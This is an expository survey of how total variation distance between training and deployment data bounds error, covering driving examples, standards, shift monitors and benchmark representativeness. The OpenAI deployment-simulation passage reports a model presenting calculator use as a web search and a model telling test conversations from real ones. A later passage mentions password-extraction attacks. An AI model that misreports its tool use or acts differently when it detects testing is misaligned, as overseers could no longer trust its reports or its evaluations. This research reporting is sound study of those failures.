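Suppose the car maker allows an average error of 5%. The model's measured error on images from the training distribution is 2.6%, and its error rates range from 1% on clear days to 20% on wet nights. The admissible distance is (0.05 − 0.026)/(0.20 − 0.01) = 0.126. The actual distance is 0.15, so the rule rejects the dataset, even though the real error in use is an acceptable 4.7%. This happens because the rule uses the worst case for that distance, which is an error of 5.45%.

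If engineers cannot assume that the error rate within each condition stays the same, they have to use a range of 1, which lowers the largest allowed distance to 0.024. This limit is hard to apply because, with 32 categories and 10,000 examples from each source, the estimated distance averages about 0.03 even when both sources have the same distribution.

After the rejection, the engineers could replace a random share of the training and test images with images from deployment. If the model's error rate in each condition stayed the same, they would have to replace 60% of the images before the dataset passed. Replacing images reduces the distance from 0.15, but it also adds wet nights to the test set, which raises the measured error and lowers the admissible distance from 0.126. Improving the model where it is weakest is more effective. If the error on wet nights fell from 20% to 17%, the measured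 error would fall to 2.45% and the loss range to 0.16. The admissible distance would then rise to 0.159, and the original dataset would pass.

Engineers who know all the frequencies and error rates can calculate the 4.7% error without the rule. The rule is more useful before the model exists, when buyers usually have to decide about data. A buyer might plan for a test error of at most 3% and an error of at most 15% in every condition. If the permitted error is 5%, any dataset within (0.05 − 0.03)/0.15 = 0.133 of the deployment distribution is acceptable, as long as the finished model meets both targets.

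The numbers in the rule are estimates. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which concerns AI agents whose supporting software changes over time, includes a similar calculation for the tasks in evaluation and deployment. It fixes the task categories in advance, measures the total variation distance between their frequencies in the two settings, and adds a margin for sampling error and a further allowance. If the categories weren't fixed first, a team could try several groupings and report the one with the smallest distance.

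The next table applies such a margin to the road example. It uses the highest plausible values for the measured error and the error on wet nights, and treats the 1% error on clear days as exact. The margin for the distance is still √(3/n). The probability that all three allowances are large enough is at least 90%.

| Examples from each source | Admissible distance | Margin for sampling error | Largest estimate that passes |
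|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.055 | None |
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.114 | 0.005 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 examples from each source, no dataset can pass, even one that matches deployment perfectly. This is mainly because few of the test images show wet nights, so the error rate in those conditions is uncertain. Collecting more test images of wet nights would reduce this uncertainty at a much lower cost than enlarging the whole collection.

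### Who sets the budget

Safety targets for vehicles concern harm, such as injuries per million hours of driving, so a permitted error of 5% per image is not a safety target. Whether one misread image leads to an injury depends on how many images the car takes before it has to brake, on its other sensors and on whether errors occur together. The engineers who design the whole vehicle therefore have to convert its safety target into an error rate for the model.

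The car specification ISO/PAS 8800 does not do this for them. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already broken the vehicle's risk target down into error rates and assigned them to the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption fails for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and can ask the driver to take over. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving safety requirements from sources that include the system's functions, the safety requirements assigned to it, the definition of its inputs and weaknesses found during operation. These sources are starting points for an argument and do not yield a number by themselves.

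The specification's definition of representative data also does not specify how closely their distribution must match the environment. Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance and propose turning each property of the data into measurable requirements and recording which safety requirement each one serves. A limit derived from an error budget would fit this scheme, because the budget identifies the error rate that the limit protects.

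### Who chooses the categories

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that safety guidelines require good coverage of the operating domain but let industry standards or experts set the boundaries between categories. Where those boundaries fall can decide whether a dataset passes. Suppose the car maker permits an error of only 4%. If it records only whether an image shows day or night, the distance is 0.10. The measured error is 1.6% by day and 5% by night, so the loss range is 0.034 and the admissible distance is about 0.41. The dataset passes easily, and its predicted error is at most 2.9%.

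The real error is still 4.7%, above the permitted 4%. The rule fails because a larger share of nights are wet in use than in training, which raises the error at night from 5% to 8.75%. Coarse categories reduce the measured distance and also average out differences in error rate, which raises the admissible distance. With all four conditions, the admissible distance would be 0.074, and the rule would correctly reject the dataset. The categories need to separate any conditions that differ in error rate and may change in frequency. Engineers can find some of these conditions by examining a model's mistakes.

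In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out that experts' descriptions of an operational design domain are often incomplete, because factors such as weather interact in ways that are hard to foresee. They derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each record contributes a score that is highest at the recorded condition and falls with distance from it, and a new condition belongs to the domain if its combined score is high enough. The method merges near-identical records, and the number merged does not affect the boundary, so engineers can use it to identify which conditions belong to the domain but still have to find out how often each one occurs.

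### Who chooses the reference population

European aviation guidance is more specific about tests than the car specification, but it also sets no limit. The regulator, EASA, is basing its rules for artificial intelligence on an earlier concept paper about machine learning. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first formal proposal appeared in November 2025 and that a second, planned for 2026, was to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. An EASA research project also produced a guide for choosing methods to check whether data are complete and representative.

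The concept paper asks developers to show that their data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, and it names statistical tests for doing so. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that one of these, the chi-squared test, was useless for their 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data. It rejected even a quantity that matched its target almost perfectly, as tests of equality tend to do with so much data.

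They therefore measure the size of the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V, and propose their own grades. Cramér's V is calculated by dividing the chi-squared statistic by the number of examples and taking the square root of the result.

| Grade | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
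| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

These grades come from general statistical conventions, and Stefani and colleagues stress that they are not regulatory limits. In the road example, the divergence of 0.096 is "good" and the Cramér's V of 0.37 is "poor", but the grades have no connection to a model's errors, so neither grade can be used to predict whether the error in use will stay below 5%. Stefani and colleagues require an acceptable grade on both measures and suggest stricter limits for quantities that matter more for safety. Their test of representativeness compares each quantity separately, so it can miss changes in how quantities occur together.

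The results of Stefani and colleagues also depend heavily on the reference distribution they chose. They recommend basing it on real records if these exist, then on representative simulations, then on a physical argument, and finally on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they say engineers should mark the quantity as undefined. They had no real records for their demonstration and relied on assumptions, including that the difference in altitude between two aircraft follows a broad bell curve over a range of 2,800 feet in either direction. Most of the simulated data lay within 500 feet, so the divergence was 1.04, a clear "fail", although Cramér's V was "good" at 0.17. They attribute the failure partly to the assumed curve, because real encounters also concentrate at small differences in altitude. The data might have passed against a better reference.

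Even with real records, the car maker has to decide whose driving they should describe. Its deployment distribution, with 30% wet roads, might be the average of a dry region with 10% and a rainy region with 50%. The training images contain 15%, so they are at least 0.35 away from driving in the rainy region, although the distance from the average is only 0.15. A limit that keeps the average error rate low can therefore still allow a much higher error rate in the rainy region. To protect drivers there too, the car maker would have to apply the rule to each region separately, using records from cars driven in that region.

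## Checking the inputs a deployed model receives

A dataset that matches a model's use at release can stop matching it later, because roads, patients and users change. Engineers can watch for this by repeatedly comparing live inputs with a stored sample. Total variation distance limits how quickly any such monitor can detect a shift, but most published monitors calculate other measures. A recent project on language models uses the distance directly to compare test tasks with real requests.

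### The monitoring loop

Before release, engineers store a reference sample, usually from the training data or the test set, and choose a threshold. The running system collects live inputs until it has filled a window, for example 100 images. Software then calculates a distance or a test statistic to compare the window with the reference sample. If the result is below the threshold, the system starts the next window; otherwise, it raises an alarm.

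How operators respond to an alarm depends on how much time they have. A car can slow down or ask the driver to take over, and a hospital can have doctors check the model's output. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats an alarm as a sign that operators may need to stop the deployment and retrain the model. Retraining usually needs labelled examples from the new conditions. A monitor of inputs does not supply these, and it also misses pure concept shift, where the relationship between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not.

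### Window length, false alarms and delay

Suppose each car stores one image per minute, far enough apart for the images to be nearly independent, and the monitor counts images of wet roads. In the road example, these make up 15% of the reference images and 30% of the images in use. Suppose also that the shift starts at the beginning of a window. Each alarm threshold in the table is the lowest count that fewer than 1% of ordinary windows reach.

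| Window | Alarm at | Chance that one window detects the shift | Average time to alarm | False alarms per 100 hours without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 images | 9 wet roads | 32% | 1.3 hours | 1.9 |
| 100 images | 25 wet roads | 89% | 1.9 hours | 0.4 |
| 400 images | 78 wet roads | Almost 100% | 6.7 hours | 0.1 |

The shortest window is the fastest here but gives the most false alarms. It loses most of its speed advantage if the shift is smaller. If wet roads rise only to 20%, the average times are about 9, 13 and 11 hours. A shift that starts partway through a window is also harder to detect, because a window with equal numbers of old and new images is only half as far from the reference as one with only new images.

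*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that longer windows generally improved detection in overhead images. It identifies two sources of delay, collecting enough images and processing them, but its experiments measured only processing time because collection time depends on how fast images arrive in each application.

Thresholds copied from other projects can make a monitor useless. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn from the reference data, so every alarm was false. One monitor used the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring. The index sorts a quantity into bins and adds up (Q − P) · ln(Q/P) over the bins, which gives the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. With the usual threshold of 0.2, the monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days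 for batches of 50 records, on 12 days for batches of 150, and on none for batches of 300. These false alarms again come from the upward bias of plug-in estimates. With 50 records in ten bins, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 days per month at every batch size. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many smooth functions of the data, gave similarly few false alarms but missed nearly every real shift. Singh also reports that correcting for multiple tests reduces both false alarms and sensitivity, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without the correction. The study covers only one dataset.

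False alarms also accumulate over time. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) studies monitors that limit the overall chance of a false alarm, however long they run. These monitors place imaginary bets that new inputs will rank unusually high or low among all inputs so far. Without a shift, no betting strategy can win systematically, so a large gain is evidence of a shift. The bets lose money while nothing changes, so the monitor has less to bet with when a shift comes and takes longer to detect it. One monitor's median detection delay grew about ninefold when 4,000 ordinary inputs came before the shift.

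### The fewest inputs that can reveal a shift

However clever the statistics, a small shift cannot show up reliably in a few inputs. Let δ be the total variation distance between single inputs from the reference and from current use. The best coupling pairs the two so that a share 1 − δ of the pairs match. In a batch of n independent pairs, all of them match with probability (1 − δ)^n. The distance between whole batches is therefore limited:

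TV between batches of n inputs ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^n

Whether a monitor raises an alarm depends on the batch, so the probability of an alarm can differ between shifted and ordinary batches by at most the batch distance. A monitor that detects 95% of shifts and raises false alarms in 5% of ordinary batches therefore needs a batch distance of at least 0.9. If δ is 0.01, then 0.99^n must fall to 0.1, which takes at least 230 inputs even if the monitor knows both distributions exactly.

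Some shifts can be detected with as few images as this limit allows. If 1% of the images in use show snow and the reference contains none, a single snowy image proves the shift, and 230 images have a 90% chance of including one. But if the share of night images rises from 50% to 51%, the distance is also 0.01, and detecting the shift with the same reliability takes about 27,000 images. In the road example, where δ is 0.15, the bound gives a minimum of 15 images, while a monitor that counts wet roads needs about 80.

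### SafeML and its thresholds

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) was an early proposal to use the monitoring loop for safety. During training, the software stores how each input feature is distributed within each class. In use, it collects a buffer of inputs, groups them by the class the model assigns, and compares their distributions with the stored ones. The system accepts the model's output if the distributions are close and hands control to a person or another program if they are far apart. In borderline cases, it can collect more data first.

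For SafeML, Aslansefat and colleagues tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Kuiper, Anderson–Darling and Wasserstein distances, and a combination of the last two. All of these are based on the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a sample at or below each value. Their derivation starts with the overlap between two density curves, which equals one minus the total variation distance, but then replaces it with other quantities. They don't explain why they left out total variation distance. A likely reason is that cumulative distributions can be computed directly from samples, whereas total variation distance requires sorting continuous measurements into bins first. SafeML compares features one at a time, so it can miss changes in their combinations.

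The distances were meant to estimate a model's accuracy without labels, with mixed results. On an artificial dataset with two features, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gave an estimate of about 93% for four good classifiers, whose true accuracy was at least 97% in all ten test runs. The estimates were furthest off, and too high, for a poor linear classifier, whose true accuracy averaged 59% and fell to 51% in the worst run. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gave 77% for this classifier, and the combined measure gave 99%.

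Aslansefat and colleagues also ran the method on simulated network traffic, using a sliding window of 1,500 records. The distances rose and fell with most of the attacks, but one type of attack had too few records to make a visible difference. They suggest using a shorter window for such attacks, which would make the measurements noisier.

The original proposal left open how large the buffer and the threshold should be. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues addressed both in a driving simulator in *Keep your Distance* (2022). A standard power calculation gave a minimum buffer of 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. The buffer probably holds less information than its sample count suggests, because neighbouring frames are far from independent.

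To set the threshold, they started with the distance between the training data and the examples that a model misclassified in testing, then raised this value in small steps. They counted an alarm as correct if the model got all 120 frames wrong and as false if it got at least 96 right, which leaves out the batches in between. Some thresholds separated the two kinds of batch fairly well for moderate drivers, but the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous drivers, who ignored every traffic sign and drove 30% above the speed limit. A threshold that works in one set of conditions may therefore fail in riskier ones.

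Later versions of SafeML handle images, time series and numerical predictions, and a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92005, cites the method. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated vehicle convoy in which a model reads traffic signs. The monitor compares each image with the training data by Wasserstein distance, separately for red, green and blue, and flags the image as unreliable if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or less. A probabilistic network combines this result with speed, spacing and sensor quality, and can switch the car to a simpler form of cruise control. If the p-values are accurate, up to 3% of ordinary images would trigger the warning, so the system has to tolerate frequent false alarms. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold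 tuning as a challenge.

### Comparing shift detectors

The most useful input to a monitor may be the model's own output. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, altered two standard collections of small images in various ways, including adding noise, rotating pictures and removing examples of one class. They then tested different detectors on the altered images. The table gives the share of shifts that each detector found, by the number of altered images available.

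| What the detector compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities for each class | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| The raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| The model's final answers only | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| A classifier trained to tell the datasets apart | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The first two detectors apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each number separately and tighten the threshold to allow for the number of tests. Class probabilities cannot have a larger total variation distance than the pixels they come from. But there are only ten of them, compared with hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the threshold is tightened much less, which probably explains why they worked better. The trained classifier comes closest to measuring total variation distance, but it needs data to learn from and did poorly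 with 100 images or fewer.

The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of detector. Using class probabilities and 100 images, Rabanser and colleagues detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. With 10,000 images, they detected only 54% of the small shifts. They tested each shift once, and they leave continuous monitoring, where successive inputs resemble each other, as an open problem.

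### The case for statistical guarantees in digital health

Few medical AI products have such monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan to monitor them after release. Clinicians often check average performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. An average can also hide a decline in one group of patients.

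Dolin and colleagues want monitors with known error rates, and they propose monitoring in two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, the second tests whether performance has dropped by more than a limit users set in advance. This order requires fewer labels, which are scarce in medicine, but if the first test misses a change, the second does not run.

The first stage tests for exact equality, so with enough patients it will almost always detect a change. A limit on total variation distance would avoid this, but Dolin and colleagues do not list that distance among the possible tests, which include Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and maximum mean discrepancy. They also leave out language models because they consider monitoring still unsolved even for models that make simple predictions.

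### Comparing requests to language models

Almost no two long requests to a language model are identical, so comparing raw requests is as uninformative as comparing raw photographs. One solution is to sort the requests into categories with another model and compare how often each category occurs.

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents, which are language models that read, write and run software. They collected about 20,000 real sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label each one on six axes with 171 categories in total, then compared these requests with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used test in which agents work on problems in existing software projects. The last column is for 300 requests they selected for a new benchmark.

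| Axis | Distance of SWE-bench from real requests | Distance of the 300 selected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Broad type of task | 0.724 | 0.012 |
| Specific type of task | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Usage scenario | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Broad technical domain | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Specific technical domain | 0.532 | 0.023 |
| Role of the user | 0.249 | 0.006 |

Much of the difference comes from bug fixing, which makes up 67% of SWE-bench but only 14% of the real requests that have a task label. A good score on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence of how well these agents do the other work people give them.

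Shi and colleagues built the new benchmark by setting a quota for every category and repeatedly picking the request that filled the largest remaining gaps, which is why the distances in the last column are so small. With ten equally common categories, a random sample of 300 would have an average distance of about 0.07. The algorithm matches each axis separately, so combinations such as bug fixing by students could still differ more. Shi and colleagues then narrowed the 300 requests to 129 suitable tasks, using votes by the labelling model and human review of borderline cases. They considered the quotas at this stage too, but the published distances apply only to the 300. They intend to repeat the procedure as usage changes, which would make it a slow monitor of the benchmark.

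The distances depend considerably on the labels. Only 7,590 of the 14,603 requests received a task type. The distance is 0.724 if "no label" counts as a category of its own, but 0.47 if the unlabelled requests are left out, because 53% of the labelled requests are programming, compared with all of the SWE-bench tasks. The labelling model also worked from summaries of the real requests but from the original problem statements in SWE-bench, so some of the measured difference could come from the summaries.

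Over months of monitoring, an update to the labelling model might move 5% of requests from "programming" to "data analysis". The distance can then rise by 0.05 even though users are asking for the same things. Engineers can avoid this by relabelling the reference sample with each new version of the model. If the list of categories is fixed, a new kind of request would end up in an old category or without a label.

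### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes how the company reduces the mismatch by testing new models on recent traffic. It takes conversations with an earlier model, removes the last response and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders count how often the new responses show each of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real traffic to check how well the first count predicted the model's behaviour.

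The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the 13. But over all 20 behaviours, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. In the worst case, the simulation predicted that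 the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as in how web searches worked, rather than from differences in the inputs. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from that of GPT-5.2. Changing only the conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. Older data made the forecasts worse. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. OpenAI tested WildChat because outside researchers generally cannot see private conversations.

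The study also implies a lower bound on total variation distance, although Williams and colleagues do not calculate one. They asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It answered "test" for at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests and for 5.4% of the real ones, so the distance between those tests and real traffic is at least about 0.93. It answered "test" for 5.1% of simulated conversations, almost the same rate as for real ones, but a better classifier might still tell the two apart.

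Replaying old conversations cannot show how people will use a model with new abilities. The simulation also replaces only one response. In real use, each response influences what the user writes next, so the deployment distribution depends partly on the model. Williams and colleagues therefore present their forecasts as estimates for the sampled traffic, which excludes business customers, conversations with attached files and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

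## Dangers that a small distance can miss

A dataset can be close to its deployment distribution and still produce a model that hurts people. A small total variation distance limits how much the average loss can change, but this gives little protection against harms that are very rare or that fall on a small group. The distance also measures only how the dataset differs from the deployment distribution, so it misses any fault they share. A few hundred malicious documents among millions of ordinary ones barely change the distance.

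### Harms rarer than the distance

Suppose a driving system causes an injury in one in a million cases under the training distribution. A total variation distance of 0.001 means that the probability of any event can rise by up to 0.001, so the injury rate could reach 1,001 in a million, about a thousand times higher. This would happen if 0.1% of the cases the system met in use were of a new kind that always led to an injury.

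Requiring a smaller distance is impractical. To keep the rate to two in a million, the engineers would need a distance of at most 0.000001. Even with only a few recorded categories, the margin for sampling error, √(3/n), falls that low only when n, the number of examples from each source, reaches three trillion.

Engineers also need evidence for the original rate. If the true rate is one in a million, the probability of no injuries in n independent cases is (1 − 0.000001)^n, which falls to 5% at about three million cases. Engineers need about that many harm-free cases to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Adding a distance of 0.001 then raises the limit for deployment to about 0.1%. They could have supported that limit with only 3,000 harm-free cases from deployment itself.

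*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) constructs a more extreme example. The paper studies AI systems that developers evaluate on perhaps a million inputs but that then receive billions in use. An earlier method for forecasting the worst failure gives each input a risk score, such as the probability of a harmful response. It then fits a line to the highest scores from the evaluation and extends the line to rarer inputs.

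In one construction, evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution, so one input in N scores above ln N. Deployment scores follow the same distribution, except that a fraction 2/N of them come from a copy shifted up by ln N + D, where D can be any positive number. With N at one million and D at 10, the score that one input in a million exceeds is 13.8 in evaluation and at least 23.8 in deployment. Scores above 23.8 occur about once in 22 billion evaluation inputs, but at least once in 500,000 deployment inputs.

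This difference is tiny by the usual measures. Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most about 0.00003, and Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.00005. Schwarzer and Niekum do not give the total variation distance, but it can be at most 0.000002, because only two inputs in a million come from the new part. Increasing D makes the worst case worse without raising this limit. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a sufficiently cautious forecast could still be high enough, so the construction does not make every method fail at a given size.

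Rare failures can surprise engineers even when the distance is zero. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a small language model has to keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. The strongest attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment set of 891 prompts from the same distribution usually contains at least one. The problem also occurs with real prompts. On user messages marked as toxic, the forecast of the risk that a response would begin with an offensive word was too low for all eleven language models Schwarzer and Niekum tested.

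The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the line through its evaluation scores predicts the worst deployment scores. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The fine-tuning needs large sets of scored inputs that include the rare kinds of input, so it would not help with a danger that nobody has sampled.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues more generally that small shifts can invalidate claims about what an AI system can do. The argument uses "cliff sets", groups of tasks where performance collapses and which a small shift can reach. Such a shift can be constructed by giving any task the system fails a share η of the new distribution and scaling everything else down to make room. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is then at most η, but the system fails on at least a share η of the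 tasks in the new one.

Majumdar's proof shows that a shift can falsify a claim of broad competence if η exceeds the share of failures that the claim allows. It does not support Majumdar's broader conclusion that arbitrarily small shifts can do so. If a claim allows failures on 1% of tasks and the system currently fails on 0.5%, no shift smaller than 0.005 can falsify it. A limit of 0.001 on the distance would therefore protect this claim, but it would not protect a claim that allows only one failure in a million.

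### Capping the density ratio

The best reply to the problem of rare harm is to limit the density ratio instead of the distance. If no example is more than ρ times as likely in deployment as in training, then no event is either:

Q(A) ≤ ρ · P(A), for every event A

The limit on a harm's rate is now ρ times its original rate. In the road example, ρ is 3, the ratio for wet nights. If the rate of injuries within each condition stays the same, an overall rate of one in a million can rise to at most three in a million. The distance of 0.15 alone would allow it to rise to 15%.

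For common errors, the cap can give a weaker limit than the bounded-loss inequality. Under the cap, the model's average error of 2.6% could triple to 7.8%, while the sharper form of the inequality gave a limit of 5.45%. Engineers can calculate both limits and use the lower one.

It takes a lot of data to establish a cap on the ratio of a condition's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training, because the cap depends on the condition with the highest ratio, which is often rare. A sample of 1,000 images from each source would contain about 50 wet nights from training and 150 from deployment, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 2.2 to 4.1. For a condition that occurs once in a million examples in both sources, showing that the ratio is below 3 would take roughly ten million examples from each. If a condition occurs in deployment but never in training, no finite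 cap exists.

Broad categories can also hide a high ratio. Suppose that one in 100 wet nights in the training data has standing water, compared with one in five in deployment. Wet nights are three times as common in deployment, so wet nights with standing water are 60 times as common. If all the injuries happen on those nights, the injury rate rises from one to 60 in a million, and a cap based on the four recorded conditions is too low by a factor of 20.

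Schwarzer and Niekum show that a narrower cap is enough for forecasting the worst case. It applies only to the share of inputs whose risk score exceeds each high threshold. If this share is at most three times as large in deployment as in evaluation, the score exceeded by one in a billion deployment inputs is at most the score exceeded by one in three billion evaluation inputs. Engineers could therefore forecast as if they expected three times as many inputs. They can compare the two shares directly only at scores that both samples reach, and beyond those they have to assume something about the shape of the tail.

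The harm rate under the training distribution also needs more evidence. With a cap of 3, it must be at most one in three million to guarantee at most one injury per million cases in use. Supporting that rate takes about nine million cases without harm.

### Small groups

Suppose 0.5% of the people in a pedestrian dataset use wheelchairs. If every image of them changes, perhaps because a new model of wheelchair replaces the old one, and the other images stay the same, the total variation distance is at most 0.005. A detector that missed 2% of wheelchair users might then miss all of them, but its average error would rise by only 0.49 percentage points.

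When group membership is recorded and each group keeps its share of the data, the overall distance is a weighted average:

TV(P, Q) = Σ (group's share) × (distance within the group)

When the overall distance is limited, the distance within a group can still be as large as the limit divided by the group's share of the data. With a limit of 0.01, the distance within a group that makes up 10% of the data can be at most 0.1. Within a group of 1% or less, the distance can reach its maximum of 1, so the limit gives that group no protection.

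Han and colleagues tested classifiers that return a set of plausible answers, and in several tests the average hid failures of this kind. They used NTU-60, a collection of recordings of 60 types of human action, and changed the people, the camera view or the sensor. The share of sets that contained the correct answer fell on average, but for the worst type of action it fell faster and nearly reached zero. If all 60 types are equally common, a complete failure on one lowers the average by only 1.7 percentage points.

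Engineers can measure the distance within each group separately. To do so, they have to record which group each person belongs to and collect enough examples from each group. A random sample would need about 200,000 people to include 1,000 from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, so it is usually cheaper to collect data from small groups deliberately.

This does not help with groups that nobody has thought to record. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for subgroups where a model's performance has declined. In one simulation, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed for 7.8% of the data, and the method searched for affected subgroups of at least 5%. A group of 0.5% is a tenth of that minimum. Lowering the minimum would leave fewer examples in each candidate group and many more groups to test, so chance differences would be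 harder to rule out.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Coverage measures check only whether each condition occurs, not how often. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed one for comparing datasets, which later papers call set-difference combinatorial coverage. It is based on a method from software testing, where most failures come from interactions between a few settings. Engineers list the combinations of feature values that occur in each dataset, taking, say, two features at a time. The measure is the share of one dataset's combinations that are missing from the other.

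In the earlier example, snow appeared in one deployment image in a thousand and in no training images, and the total variation distance was only 0.001. If the engineers record the weather as clear, wet or snowy and the time as day or night, deployment contains six combinations and training contains four, so the coverage difference is 2/6, or 0.33. In the original road example, all four combinations occur in both datasets, so the coverage difference is 0, even though wet nights are three times as common in deployment. The two measures are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

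The evidence that coverage predicts errors is mixed. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in a simplified map of the images that another network had learned. An image is uncovered if two of its feature values never occur together in an upright digit.

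| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 24% | 9% |
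| 90° | 17% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 21% | 9% |

The last two columns support the idea, since the network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle. But at 45 degrees, about three quarters of its errors were on covered images, because there were far more of them. Passing a coverage check is therefore weak evidence that a model will get an image right.

The third column barely changes as accuracy falls from 95% to 17%, although it is the natural measure for safety because it shows how much of the new data is unfamiliar. The reverse measure, in the fourth column, does change with accuracy, but this relation disappeared in initial experiments without the learned map. The other three features stay nearly the same however much a digit is rotated, so they could not reveal the shift.

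Cody and colleagues also tested two networks on digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. One had been trained on digits rotated by 15 degrees, and the other on a mixture of digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. The mixture reduced the number of uncovered test images from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 85%. Better coverage could explain the higher accuracy, but so could the mixture's other advantages: it had a third more images, and some were rotated by 30 degrees, as in the test.

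In a later study, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) cite earlier findings that the usefulness of coverage is "highly dataset-dependent". They tried to make coverage more useful with learned features that move examples of different classes further apart. Using six datasets, on subjects including wine, rice and breast cancer, they measured how much coverage differed between the test examples that a classifier got right and those it got wrong. Learned features increased this difference in 10 of 18 comparisons, did not change it significantly in five and reduced it in three, all involving the rice data.

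These results probably overstate the benefit. Each comparison used the best of three learning methods, and the methods had already been given the correct answers for the test examples. The difference in coverage could also be partly due to the number of examples, because an accurate classifier gets far more examples right than wrong, and a larger set contains more combinations.

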